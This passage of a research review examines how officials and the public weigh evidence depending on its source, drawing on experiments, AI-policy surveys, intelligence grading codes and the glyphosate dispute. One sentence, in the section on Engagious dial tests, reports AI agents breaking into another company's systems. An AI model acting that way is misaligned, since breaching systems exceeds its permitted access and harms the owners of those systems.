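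Civil servants would accept an effect 5.4 percentage points smaller in exchange for the expert's recommendation, and 6.4 points smaller for an evaluation from their own country instead of one from another region. Both reductions are large compared with the effect of the median cash transfer programme in a collection of 36 studies, which raised enrolment by 5.1 points. But the estimates are very imprecise, with 95% intervals from about −0.5 to 11.3 points for the recommendation and from 0.3 to 12.5 points for the local evaluation.

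The figure of 5.4 points also makes the expert's influence look larger than it was. The model implies that a civil servant choosing between two otherwise identical programmes would pick the recommended one about 56% of the time. If instead one programme raised enrolment by ten points more than the other, the civil servant would pick it only about 62% of the time. The recommendation was equivalent to 5.4 points of enrolment partly because the civil servants responded weakly to enrolment.

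The experiment compared a recommendation with no recommendation, so it shows the value of an endorsement but not whether that value depends on which adviser gives it. The preference for local evidence may still matter for AI, where a few American companies produce many of the test results that other governments rely on. A government with its own testing institute might give that institute's findings more weight than a foreign company's, even if the company's test was better.

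### A large effect makes the evidence look better

The People Lab, a research group at Harvard, used a conjoint experiment to test what kinds of evidence lead local officials to recommend a programme (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026, *What policymakers want*). In this kind of survey, people choose between descriptions whose features vary at random. In November 2025, 1,713 American city and county employees compared pairs of invented programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. Each programme came with a table of 15 facts, including its effect, its cost and how it had been evaluated.

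| Change in the description | Rise in the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | 28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable politics | 8.9 |
| Low instead of high cost | 5.7 |
| Statistically significant instead of insignificant result | 4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 (not significant) |

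A focus group is a guided discussion that reveals very little about whether a programme reduced evictions. A randomised experiment can show what the programme caused, because it compares similar people who did and did not take part. Even so, a large effect impressed the officials about as much when it came from a focus group as when it came from an experiment.

Spohn and colleagues think a halo effect may explain this. In a halo effect, one attractive feature makes people think better of unrelated ones. The officials rated the evidence for programmes with large effects as more trustworthy than that for programmes with no effect, by about a third of a standard deviation, even though the researchers had assigned methods and effects independently. They also thought the large effects were more likely to hold elsewhere, by about half as much. A careful reader would trust large effects less, because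 small studies are more likely to overestimate them, as Vivalt and Coville point out.

In pilot surveys, Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 facts and tables with more than 20, which is some evidence against the possibility that officials skimmed a crowded table and stopped at the most interesting row. The sample is a bigger concern. Only 0.7% of the 227,721 people they emailed took part, and 2.5% of those, about 43 people, held elected office. Nearly three quarters leaned Democratic. People who answer an unsolicited email about research probably care about evidence more than their colleagues do, so the typical local official may pay even less attention to methods.

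Nakajima's officials cared much more about sample size than the People Lab's did. When she asked them to choose between two studies of charter schools, raising the number of students from 500 to 2,000 increased a study's chance of selection by 10.9 percentage points. Covering 10 sites instead of one added 14 points. But her descriptions left out the studies' results, so the officials had little to judge except how and where each study was done. The People Lab's officials could see the results, and seem to have given less weight to everything else because of them. Neither group had a clear preference for experiments.

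Officials do respond to the quality of evidence when the contrast is stark. In Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?*, Daniel Bergan and three colleagues describe an experiment with 232 elected local politicians. Strong evidence, from several large studies, raised support for a policy by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, from a single small study or an anecdote, barely changed it. But the two kinds of evidence also came from different sources. For cash assistance, the strong version drew on scholarly reviews and the weak one on a local news story. Some politicians may have responded to the standing of the source rather than the number of studies.

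The People Lab's experiment can't show whether officials respond to the source of evidence, because it didn't identify who had produced the evidence for any of its 15 facts. An official who ignores research methods might still respond to names, since anyone can recognise a university or a lobby without the training needed to judge a method. The Canadian analysts' ratings changed sharply when only the author's name changed.

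### Overconfidence and low weights

An official who is already well informed should give outside evidence little weight, but an official who wrongly thinks she is well informed will also discount it. Friedman's *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* shows how common this overconfidence may be. Between 2015 and 2023, he collected 63,130 judgments from 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries, all of whom were attending advanced courses in defence and security.

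Friedman asked the officials to estimate the chances that various statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. About two thirds of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question. The statements they rated as more likely were true more often, so they had some useful knowledge, but their overconfidence cancelled out its value.

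Most of the questions were about present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident about the future. They answered quickly and without the research they would do for a real decision, so the results describe their intuitions rather than a ministry's considered view.

Friedman didn't show his officials anyone else's estimates. To see how overconfidence could affect the response to one, we can return to the regulator who puts the odds of a disaster at 1 to 1,000 and hears a source report 1 to 10. Suppose τ, her uncertainty about her first belief, should again be 1, but she thinks it is smaller. The source's random error is still 0.5.

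| How unsure she thinks she is (τ) | Source she thinks is unbiased: weight and final belief | Source that may be off by a factor of ten: weight and final belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 0.80; 3.8% | 0.44; 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.50; 1.0% | 0.17; 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.20; 0.3% | 0.05; 0.1% |

In the last row, the official's final estimate is 0.3% or less whichever source she hears. She gives the trusted source four times the weight of the suspect one, but neither moves her far enough to change a decision that depends on whether the risk is above 1%.

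Overconfidence probably contributes to the low weight officials give outside estimates, but the experiments on updating suggest it isn't the main cause everywhere. Vivalt and Coville found that people who were surer of their first estimate moved less, and Bosetti and colleagues found the same among policymakers who were not negotiators. But confidence made no difference among the negotiators, who moved least of all. The civil servants at the World Bank workshops were surer of themselves than the researchers were, yet they gave new results more weight.

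Overconfidence may be fairly easy to reduce. Friedman had a random half of some groups spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been. Their average error score fell from 0.291 to 0.274, almost entirely because they became less certain. Always answering 50% would score 0.250. If the reading also made officials more open to outside estimates, a ministry could use it to increase the weight they give every source without making any source more credible. Friedman did not test whether it has that effect, or whether the improvement lasts.

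### An alarming number from a weak source

Suppose a little-known group announces a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, based on a rough model or a small survey. The People Lab's results suggest that the size of the number would draw an official's attention more than the method behind it would. If the halo effect also applies here, the official may even think better of the method because the number is large.

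Officials who ignored differences in precision would give imprecise sources too much weight and precise ones too little. Suppose the regulator with τ = 1 considers two studies and suspects neither of bias. She should give a careful study with a random error of 0.5 a weight of 0.8, and a rough one with an error of 1.5 a weight of 0.31. If both report odds of 1 to 10, her estimate should end at 3.8% if she hears only the careful study and at 0.4% if she hears only the rough one. If she instead treats both as having an error of 1, she gives each a weight of 0.5 and ends at 1% either way. The rough study then raises her estimate more than twice as far as it should, and the careful one raises it only about a quarter as far as it should.

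The form of the number also affects what officials recommend. Officials in the People Lab's study were over 10 percentage points more likely to recommend a programme with a large effect when the table gave the effect as a percentage change than when it gave the same effect in percentage points. A group that wants attention could therefore announce that a new model has doubled some risk, rather than that it has raised the risk from 0.1% to 0.2%.

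But officials may resist an alarming number. The large effects in the People Lab's tables were plausible and welcome, whereas a 10% chance of catastrophe would seem implausible and unwelcome to someone who thinks the risk is negligible. Himmelstein's work suggests that people give less weight to advice very far from their own opinion. And if officials favour good news, as Vivalt and Coville found, they would probably give a frightening estimate less weight than a reassuring one.

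That last inference is weaker than it looks. In Vivalt and Coville's experiment, a higher number was always good news, because it meant the programme worked better. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants were drawn to good news or to claims of large effects. For AI risk, a higher number is bad news, so these two tendencies would move officials in opposite directions.

Friedman's data give some support to the second reading. He asked some officials for the chance that a statement was true and others for the chance that its opposite was true. The two averages should add up to about 100%, but they came to 110%, so officials were too ready to believe whichever claim he put to them. An official with this habit would overrate the chance that a model is dangerous if asked whether it is dangerous, and the chance that it is safe if asked whether it is safe. The developer or campaigner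 who framed the question would therefore have some influence over her answer even before she considered who they were.

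## Who delivers the message about AI: legislators and the public

The experiments described so far concern wages, drugs, climate change and schools. No published experiment appears to have given policymakers the same AI risk estimate attributed to a forecaster, a developer and an auditor, so nobody yet knows how much the attribution changes the weight they give it. The nearest evidence about AI comes from an experiment on what catches the attention of American state legislators, a small survey of the same people, a campaigner's account of her meetings with British parliamentarians, and several studies of the public.

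### Emails to American state legislators

In late 2021, the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a non-partisan AI think tank to email the offices of all American state legislators, more than 7,300 in total. They describe the experiment in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023). Every email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI policy, but the rest of the content varied at random:

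- Some emails told a story, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of a man named Robert Williams because of facial recognition software.
- Some gave neutral, factual information about AI, with links to fact sheets.
- The rest, which served as the control, described the think tank and linked to its website.

Each kind of email came in two versions, one about economic and technological competition and the other about ethics, for six emails in all. Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked through to the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

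Expert information raised engagement by 28% compared with the control email, and stories raised it by 34%. In a later London School of Economics blog post, Schiff and Schiff put the figure for stories at 30%. These are relative increases, so if 10% of offices had responded to the control email, about 12.8% would have responded to expert information and 13.4% to a story. Schiff and Schiff conclude that expert information and stories worked equally well, as did the economic and ethical versions. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and resources, and in states that had not yet passed laws on AI.

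Schiff and Schiff varied the content of the emails, but the same think tank sent all of them. "Expert information" in this experiment meant facts and fact sheets. The experiment therefore could not measure a source effect, and its results don't show that legislators don't care whether a message comes from an expert.

They also measured attention rather than belief. A staff member may have clicked on behalf of the legislator, and someone who clicks on a story about facial recognition may not be convinced by it. Attention still matters, and in Hawkins's trial in Peru it depended on who sent the invitation. Schiff and Schiff's experiment suggests that, for a given sender, it also depends on what the invitation offers. The emails that focused on the sender attracted the least interest, although this may only be because a think tank's website is less interesting than a story about a wrongful arrest.

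### Partisan differences in whom legislators want to hear

In December 2021, Schiff and Schiff emailed the legislators again to invite them to take a survey. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) reports the results. Only 129 of 7,355 offices answered, less than 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

The legislators ranked seven groups from most to least important "to listen to" on AI policy. The groups were private companies, academics and think tanks, advocacy groups, members of the public, the media, the federal government, and international bodies such as the United Nations. The parties differed most on companies, which Republicans ranked a full standard deviation higher than Democrats. Democrats ranked international bodies higher than Republicans did and, less clearly, also academics and the federal government.

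Academics and think tanks ranked second on average among Democrats and third among Republicans. But both parties ranked them second on the ethical and social effects of AI, and third on security and economic competition.

The ranking doesn't establish that Republicans also find companies more believable, though if they do, they should give a developer's risk estimate more weight than Democrats do. A legislator may want to hear from companies because a law would affect them or because they employ her constituents, and still doubt what they say about risk. The categories are also too broad to isolate the sources that matter here. "Private companies" includes both an AI developer and an insurer that uses its product, and the academic category includes think tanks, which Doberstein's analysts found much less credible than universities. The legislators also answered before ChatGPT was released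 in late 2022, and few of them would have heard a developer warn about its own technology by then.

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how state legislatures debated AI bills. In 2021, Colorado considered a bill on the use of AI in insurance pricing. Insurers and chambers of commerce testified against it or asked for radical changes, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. No academics testified, and the bill passed on a party-line vote. The next year, six academics supported a bill to restrict facial recognition, only two witnesses opposed it, and it won some Republican votes.

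Jacobson and colleagues think the academics may have helped win over Republicans. However, Republicans may have found the facial recognition bill easier to accept because it restricted the police and public schools, whereas the insurance bill placed duties on private businesses. A police chiefs' association also encouraged a pause in buying the technology. Some Republicans may have found that more persuasive than the academics' testimony, because the police would have been giving up a tool of their own.

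### A campaigner's meetings with British parliamentarians

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* is the most detailed account of how politicians react to named sources of AI warnings. Its author, García Martínez, has an interest in persuading them, as she held the meetings it describes for ControlAI, an organisation that campaigns for regulation of the most advanced AI systems. The meetings took place between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians were from the House of Commons, a similar share from the House of Lords, and the rest from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

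García Martínez writes that as an adviser at a campaign group, she lacked the authority to convince a politician on her own that AI could cause human extinction. She therefore opened with a 2023 statement that reducing this risk should be a global priority, and showed politicians the list of signatories. It included the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. She recalls politicians scanning the list and taking in how important the signatories were.

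Some politicians were surprised, or even uncomfortable, that people building the technology had signed. Others argued that the chief executives were exaggerating how powerful AI is in order to attract investment. So politicians have read developers' warnings in both of the ways discussed earlier, as candour and as advertising.

When a politician dismissed the executives' warnings as hype, García Martínez pointed to people with less to gain. Hinton had left Google to speak about the risks, and some company employees had been willing to forfeit shares worth millions of dollars to do the same. This reply is sensible because these people spoke against their own interests, and a retired scientist is unlikely to share all of a chief executive's biases.

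About one in three of the politicians she met publicly supported ControlAI's campaign, which describes AI as an extinction risk and calls for regulation. She treats this as a better sign than praise, because politicians are usually polite in meetings whatever they think.

Her account can't show how much of that support was due to the names. She gives no figures comparing politicians who saw the list with those who heard the claim from her alone. Those who accepted a 45-minute meeting were probably more open to her argument than those who ignored her emails. She also showed them press articles, which they often asked to keep, and a poll by YouGov and ControlAI in which 87% of the British public wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. A politician might sign because the issue seems popular, without changing their own estimate of the risk.

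ControlAI also has reason to present its methods as successful, since García Martínez hopes other campaigners will learn from them. Her admission that a campaigner's own word carries little weight is more believable because it doesn't flatter her organisation.

### Experiments on the public

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested claims about AI from different sources on 2,142 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Participants read either nothing or one of two short texts. The positive text stated that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by far more in combination with other policies. The negative text stated that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity each year as Ireland does. Some readers of each text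 saw it attributed to scientists, and the others to a news article.

Participants then rated AI's likely effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). Those who had read nothing rated it 8.5 on average.

The results allow a rough estimate of weight because Brodeur and colleagues also asked readers to place the text on the same scale. On average, readers placed the positive text above 70 and the negative one below −70. The table uses 8.5 as the first belief and 70 or −70 as the source's estimate. Readers' average placements were more extreme than that, so the true weights would be slightly lower.

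| Text | Named source | Change in rating | Weight (upper limit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Scientists | +20.4 | 0.33 |
| Positive | News article | +20.7 | 0.34 |
| Negative | Scientist | −28.4 | 0.36 |
| Negative | News article | −30.4 | 0.39 |

Readers' views moved about a third of the way towards those in the text, whichever source they saw. Brodeur and colleagues measured more than a dozen outcomes, including support for regulation and interest in AI-enabled appliances. The source made a significant difference only to how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. With so many comparisons, one such result would probably occur by chance.

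The sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The effects in Doberstein's two Canadian examples were more than three times that size, so an effect that large would almost certainly have shown up. But scientists and journalists make a weaker contrast than universities and think tanks. A reader could reasonably, and correctly, assume that the journalist was reporting scientists' findings. Neither source had an obvious interest in the answer. An AI company would have, and readers might have discounted its claim that AI saves energy but found its admission that AI uses as much electricity as a country unusually credible.

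The experiment also shows that a policy question can miss a change in belief. The negative text lowered people's ratings of AI's environmental effect by 29 points, but raised their support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points on a scale of the same length. If one source had been half as persuasive as another, support for regulation would have differed by less than 3 points. The Chilean politicians' beliefs may also have differed in ways their policy ratings didn't show.

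An experiment from China is more directly relevant to AI risk. *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes how 635 Chinese adults each spent 40 seconds looking at an invented social media post on Weibo about an AI risk. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI system, scientists, the government, an AI company, traditional media or a popular science influencer. Participants rated how credible the information was and how much they feared AI. They also rated their trust in AI and in science before and after reading the post.

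Zhang's public description of the data gives no results, so it is not yet known whether people believed a company's warning more or less than a government's. The experiment had about 106 people per source, enough to reliably detect a difference of roughly 0.4 standard deviations between any two sources. It could miss a smaller effect, especially if Zhang corrects for comparing all 15 possible pairs. Participants reported how credible they found the warning and how much fear they felt, but they did not estimate how likely the harm was, so even a clear result would not show how much weight they gave the warning.

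*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who attended a talk and a two-sided discussion at Harvard. They estimated the probability that advanced AI, if developed unimpeded, would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the event to 70% afterward, which more than doubles the odds. Those who knew least about the subject moved the most, as the formula for weight predicts for people unsure of their initial belief. But the audience had chosen to attend, and the survey covered only one event, so there was no other speaker for comparison.

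### Whom Americans trust on AI safety

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), people most trusted university AI researchers for guidance on AI safety, followed by international bodies, AI researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists, while one in five trusted nobody.

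Bryson Gillette scored people on how well they could identify what AI systems can already do, and trust varied with the score. A quarter of people scored high, and 26% of them trusted nobody. The 15% who scored low trusted company executives and engineers as much as university and non-profit researchers, and were the only group to choose technology companies as the best body to decide whether and how to develop advanced AI.

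The pollsters described advanced AI to people and asked them to judge a list of its risks, including human extinction. If the questions followed the order of the published results, people judged the risks before they said whom they trusted, which could have made them warier of the companies building advanced AI. The Institute's support for regulation is another reason for some caution, though the finding that university researchers are widely trusted doesn't depend on anyone's view of AI. Chilean politicians also trusted academics the most.

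*Frontier AI Auditing*, which argues for independent audits of AI companies, cites polling in which Americans preferred evaluation by independent experts over companies' self-assessments and over direct testing by the government. People could hold this preference about who should do the testing without knowing or believing any particular auditor's findings.

Discussion groups run by the research company Engagious in the summer of 2026 give some idea of how Americans respond to AI developers' warnings. In two rounds of "dial tests", participants turned a dial to show their reaction as they listened to a message. The first message relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

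For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of how OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, that July. The new message was much more persuasive, and many participants, most of whom had not heard of the breach, were horrified. A concrete event may convince people who distrust the person warning them. However, Engagious also rewrote other parts of the message between rounds, and it doesn't mention assigning people to messages at random. It also doesn't say who paid for the research.

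### Whether the public can stand in for policymakers

Researchers often study the public because officials are hard to recruit. Brodeur and colleagues calculate that reliably detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes 394 people per group. A test of forecaster, developer and auditor labels would then need almost 1,200 officials. At the response rate of the state legislators' survey, researchers would have to contact about 67,000 state legislators, nine times as many as there are in the United States. If they divided that survey's 129 respondents among the three labels, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be about 0.6 standard deviations, close to the smaller of Doberstein's two examples.

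Showing each official several estimates would reduce the number needed, but putting the names side by side could exaggerate the source effect.

The public is an imperfect substitute for legislators, because politicians seem to respond differently both to evidence and to its source. MBA students, for example, ended with estimates closer to the climate models' forecasts than the policymakers in Paris did. A legislator who read the same text as Brodeur's participants may likewise move less than the third of the distance they moved, especially if her party already has a position on AI.

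Legislators may also care more about the source than the public does. *Limits of Lobbying*, which does not concern AI, describes four experiments with three lobbyists in two American state legislatures. The researchers found no evidence that the lobbyists' policy expertise changed the positions legislators took in public, but the same expertise did change them when a member of the legislature's staff provided it. This doesn't prove that the two sources differ in their effect, because the lobbyists may have had an effect too small to detect. But the result is what we would expect from people who meet lobbyists constantly and know what those lobbyists want. Most of the public has no such experience with AI companies or their critics.

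The partisan pattern also differs between legislators and the public. Republican legislators were keener than Democrats to listen to private companies, yet in the Engagious focus groups it was conservatives who were unmoved by company leaders' warnings. The two studies took place nearly five years apart and asked about different things, and a conservative might welcome a company's advice on how to regulate AI but dismiss its warning of catastrophe. Still, anyone who used the focus groups to predict how Republican legislators would treat a developer's risk estimate could easily get the direction wrong.

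Public opinion can still affect policymakers directly. García Martínez used polls in her briefings because politicians attend more to issues that matter to their constituents. If voters trust university researchers and independent experts, a government may give them a formal role in assessing AI, even if its ministers would rather listen to developers.

The results from the state legislatures also suggest that it matters who passes an estimate on. Legislators often hear about AI risks from their staff, who choose which forecasts, company reports and test results to include in a briefing. García Martínez found that few of the parliamentary staff she met knew much about AI or had time to research it. If legislators trust their staff's summaries regardless of where the content came from, the original source may matter most to the person writing the briefing.

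## Written rules for grading sources: intelligence, pesticides and the International AI Safety Report

In the experiments described so far, each official decided for herself how much the source mattered. Some institutions make part of that decision in advance, through written rules. An intelligence service may require its staff to grade every source, and a scientific agency may refuse to consider evidence that outsiders can't read.

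### The Admiralty code

The British navy's intelligence division devised the Admiralty code during the Second World War, and NATO still uses a version of it. An officer who receives an informant's report, for example, gives the source a letter and the information a number, then passes both to an analyst. The number rates "credibility", which means how likely the information is to be true, not how far people trust the source. The table gives the labels American officers used in the 1970s, when the army called this second scale "accuracy".

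| Letter | Reliability of the source | Number | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtfully true |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

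The letter depends mainly on the source's record, and the number mainly on how well the report fits everything else the service knows. Officers are supposed to choose them independently, so an implausible report can get a bad number even if it comes from a good source.

If the officer bases the number on the letter, an analyst who uses both counts the source's reliability twice. Suppose she thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the source's record justifies multiplying the odds by four. She should then give the claim a probability of 80%. If she multiplies the odds by four again because the officer marked the claim "probably true", she reaches 94%. But if he chose that mark only because he trusted the source, she has no evidence for the extra 14 percentage points.

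Officers do seem to give the source and the information matching grades. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes an American army field exercise in which matching pairs, from A1 to F6, made up about 87% of all ratings, and B2 alone made up about 74%. In a follow-up study, officers on an intelligence course departed from the model answer about 15% of the time when grading the source and 49% when grading the information. A flow chart of simple questions did not improve their ratings.

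Samet then tested how officers interpret the grades. He asked 37 army captains which report in each of 100 pairs of graded reports was more likely to be true. They also estimated how often a report with a given letter would carry a given number, and how likely a report with each grade was to be true. They repeated the tasks two weeks later.

Only about a quarter of the captains treated the two scales as independent. The number influenced their estimates of a report's truth much more than the letter did. Each captain was fairly consistent, but different captains attached very different probabilities to the same grade. Two commanders could therefore form quite different beliefs about a report marked B2, even if both trusted the officer who graded it.

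Reports from reliable sources are true more often than reports from unreliable ones, so the letters and numbers should be correlated even when an officer chooses them separately. The captains who expected this correlation may therefore have been right. The field exercise is stronger evidence of a problem, because even a usually reliable source should sometimes send a report that conflicts with other information.

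Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) ran a more recent experiment with 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts and 175 members of the public. Participants saw pairs of grades, each a letter and a number, without any report attached. They rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with those grades would be, and how likely they would be to use it. The letter and the number had similar effects on the ratings overall.

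The most revealing comparison was between A5, an improbable claim from the best source, and E1, a confirmed claim from the worst. Analysts rated E1 slightly more accurate, by about a quarter of a standard deviation, and were about equally likely to use either. But they rated A5 clearly more trustworthy, though the question was about the information, not its source. The public also rated A5 more trustworthy but saw no clear difference in accuracy.

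Asking people about trust therefore seems to draw their attention to the source. This may partly explain why Doberstein's analysts, who rated credibility, responded so strongly to authors' names, while Cruz's politicians, who rated policies, did not. Kelly and colleagues also found that analysts' willingness to use information depended on how accurate they thought it was. After controlling for perceived accuracy, they found no clear effect of trustworthiness. Stated credibility may thus be a poor guide to what analysts use, although they might respond differently to real reports than to bare grades.

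Applied to AI, the code would often produce grades that are accurate but unhelpful. A new evaluator has no record, so it would get an F. A developer's description of a model that nobody else can test would get a 6. The letter also can't show which way a source is biased, so a developer that habitually understates risk and a campaign group that exaggerates it might both get a C.

Samet suggested replacing the two grades with a single probability that takes the source's measured record into account. That would prevent double counting, but a reader who disagreed with the assessment of the source could no longer see how much that assessment had affected the probability.

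### Two verdicts on glyphosate

Glyphosate is the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, classified it as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that it was unlikely to cause cancer in people. According to EFSA's *Glyphosate* (2015), all but one of the experts from the EU's member states agreed that neither the human nor the animal evidence showed that it did.

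The European Commission uses EFSA's conclusion directly when deciding whether to approve a pesticide, whereas IARC has no regulatory power.

They also had different rules of evidence. IARC considers only publicly available studies. IARC (2018) explains that it accepts a company's study if a journal has published it, or if a regulator has released a summary detailed enough for independent scientists to review. In the EU, companies seeking approval must submit full reports of a required set of tests, and the reviewers read these alongside the published research.

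EFSA and IARC both relied on company studies for most of their animal evidence, as Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues (2017) point out in *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity*. IARC used summaries of two company studies of mice and four of rats, which regulators had published in 1993 and 2004, plus one rat study from a journal. The EU reviewers had the original company reports and five more studies they judged valid, two of mice and three of rats. Tarazona and colleagues work for EFSA and the German agency that drafted the EU assessment, so they are defending their own institutions' work.

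| Evidence | IARC | EU review |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed to glyphosate | Limited evidence of a link to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer | Very limited evidence, too weak to justify a cancer classification |
| Laboratory animals | Sufficient evidence that it causes cancer | No convincing evidence, after considering five more studies |
| Damage to DNA | Strong evidence, from glyphosate and from products containing it | Unlikely, based on glyphosate alone |

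### Why the verdicts differed

The five extra studies can't fully explain the disagreement, because the two bodies also disagreed about studies they both had. In a 1993 mouse study, four of the 50 males on the highest dose developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, while none of the other 150 males did.

If glyphosate had no effect and the four cancers occurred at random among the 200 mice, all four would fall in the highest-dose group only about 0.4% of the time. IARC relied on a trend test, which, like this calculation, uses all the groups. The EU reviewers also wanted a significant difference between a treated group and the untreated one. If four cancers occurred at random among the 100 mice in the highest-dose and untreated groups, all four would fall in the highest-dose group 5.9% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. So the cancers that counted as evidence against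 glyphosate under the trend test could be due to chance under the two-group comparison.

The EU reviewers argued that when researchers look for many kinds of tumour in many studies, some trends will appear by chance, so they checked whether other studies showed the same pattern. Three other mouse studies, at doses slightly below the highest in the 1993 study, found haemangiosarcoma in 2 of 151 treated males and 2 of 149 untreated ones. IARC did not have two of those three studies, so the difference in access probably did matter in this case.

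However, some of the additional studies did not support EFSA's conclusion. Portier, Armstrong and colleagues, in *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate*, found that unpublished mouse studies had reported significant trends for kidney tumours, haemangiosarcoma and lymphoma. The EU reviewers dismissed some of these trends because they appeared only at doses so high that general poisoning could have caused the tumours. Portier and colleagues replied that a slight loss of body weight does not show that a dose was too high. A panel that accepted all the studies but interpreted them as IARC did might well have reached IARC's conclusion.

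EFSA said the two bodies weighed the data differently mainly because they had assessed different things. The EU review covered only glyphosate itself, while IARC also considered the products sold to farmers, which contain other chemicals. This may explain much of the disagreement about DNA damage, since some products seem to cause damage that pure glyphosate does not. But it can't explain the disagreement about animal tumours, because both bodies rejected the two animal studies of commercial products as inadequate and relied on tests of glyphosate alone.

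The two bodies also considered the same research on people but disagreed about how much weight to give different methods. IARC relied mainly on studies that compared the past exposure of people with and without lymphoma. Most of the EU's experts gave more weight to the Agricultural Health Study, which followed a group of people over time and found no clear link. Portier and colleagues note that it included only 92 cases of lymphoma, compared with 650 in a combined analysis of American studies of the kind IARC relied on. The Agricultural Health Study estimated a relative risk of 1.1, with a confidence interval from 0.7 to 1.9, so it could not rule out that exposure nearly doubled the risk.

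A popular explanation at the time was that the two bodies had answered different questions. Stabroek News' *Mixed message on weed-killer reflects reality of scientific uncertainty* (2015) reported that specialists thought both were probably right in their own contexts, because IARC identifies hazards and EFSA assesses risks. A hazard can cause harm at some level of exposure, while risk also depends on how much exposure people have. IARC groups hazards by the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger, which is why plutonium and processed meat are in the same group.

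The distinction between hazard and risk is sound, but it explains little of this dispute. EFSA's conclusion, quoted by Portier and colleagues, was also about hazard: glyphosate is "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". A third assessment, by a joint meeting of the World Health Organization and the UN's food agency in 2016, did reach different conclusions about hazard and risk. The meeting could not rule out that glyphosate causes cancer in mice at very high doses, but judged that glyphosate in food was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

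So the two bodies reached different verdicts mainly because they interpreted shared evidence differently, and partly because of the extra studies and the decision to include commercial products. A broader comparison suggests that IARC's rule doesn't consistently make it stricter than the EU. Tarazona and colleagues looked at 53 pesticides that both had classified for cancer and found that they agreed on about half. The EU was stricter on 14 and IARC on 11.

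Policymakers can similarly confuse hazard with risk when a developer announces that a model has crossed a danger threshold. The announcement is closer to a finding about hazard, because the likelihood of an attack also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has and how many people want to cause harm. A forecaster who gives a low probability of an attack may therefore still agree with the developer.

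### How the two bodies answered their critics

In November 2015, Portier and more than 90 other scientists wrote to the European health commissioner to object to EFSA's assessment. Bernhard Url, EFSA's director, replied in January 2016. According to Grainews' *EU food safety watchdog hits back in glyphosate safety row*, he strongly disagreed that EFSA had failed to use open and objective criteria, and described IARC's work as a first screening that people should not compare with EFSA's fuller assessment. In *Letter from Dr Wild to Bernhard Url*, IARC's director listed this description among statements that he said were factually incorrect or implied criticism of IARC, and asked EFSA to publish his objections on its website.

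Portier and colleagues complained mainly that outsiders could not check the EU assessment. It relied on confidential company data, named no authors and blacked out nearly all its references, even those to published papers. In their view, independent scientists therefore could not review its conclusion that glyphosate does not damage DNA. EFSA answered that it had considered more evidence than IARC, including important studies IARC had not used.

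IARC faced the opposite accusation, that it had ignored reassuring evidence because companies had not published it. It replied that using only public studies lets others examine the basis of its decisions "rather than relying on appeals to authority or trust". However, IARC keeps its drafts confidential, which it says protects its scientists from pressure by vested interests. An observer from Monsanto, which makes the glyphosate weedkiller Roundup, attended the 2015 meeting and had access to the drafts.

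Critics also questioned Portier's independence. He attended IARC's meeting as an invited specialist while working part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. IARC replied that it had published this conflict of interest two months earlier and had kept him out of the group that made the decision. It added that it knew of no contract between him and lawyers suing over glyphosate at the time of the meeting.

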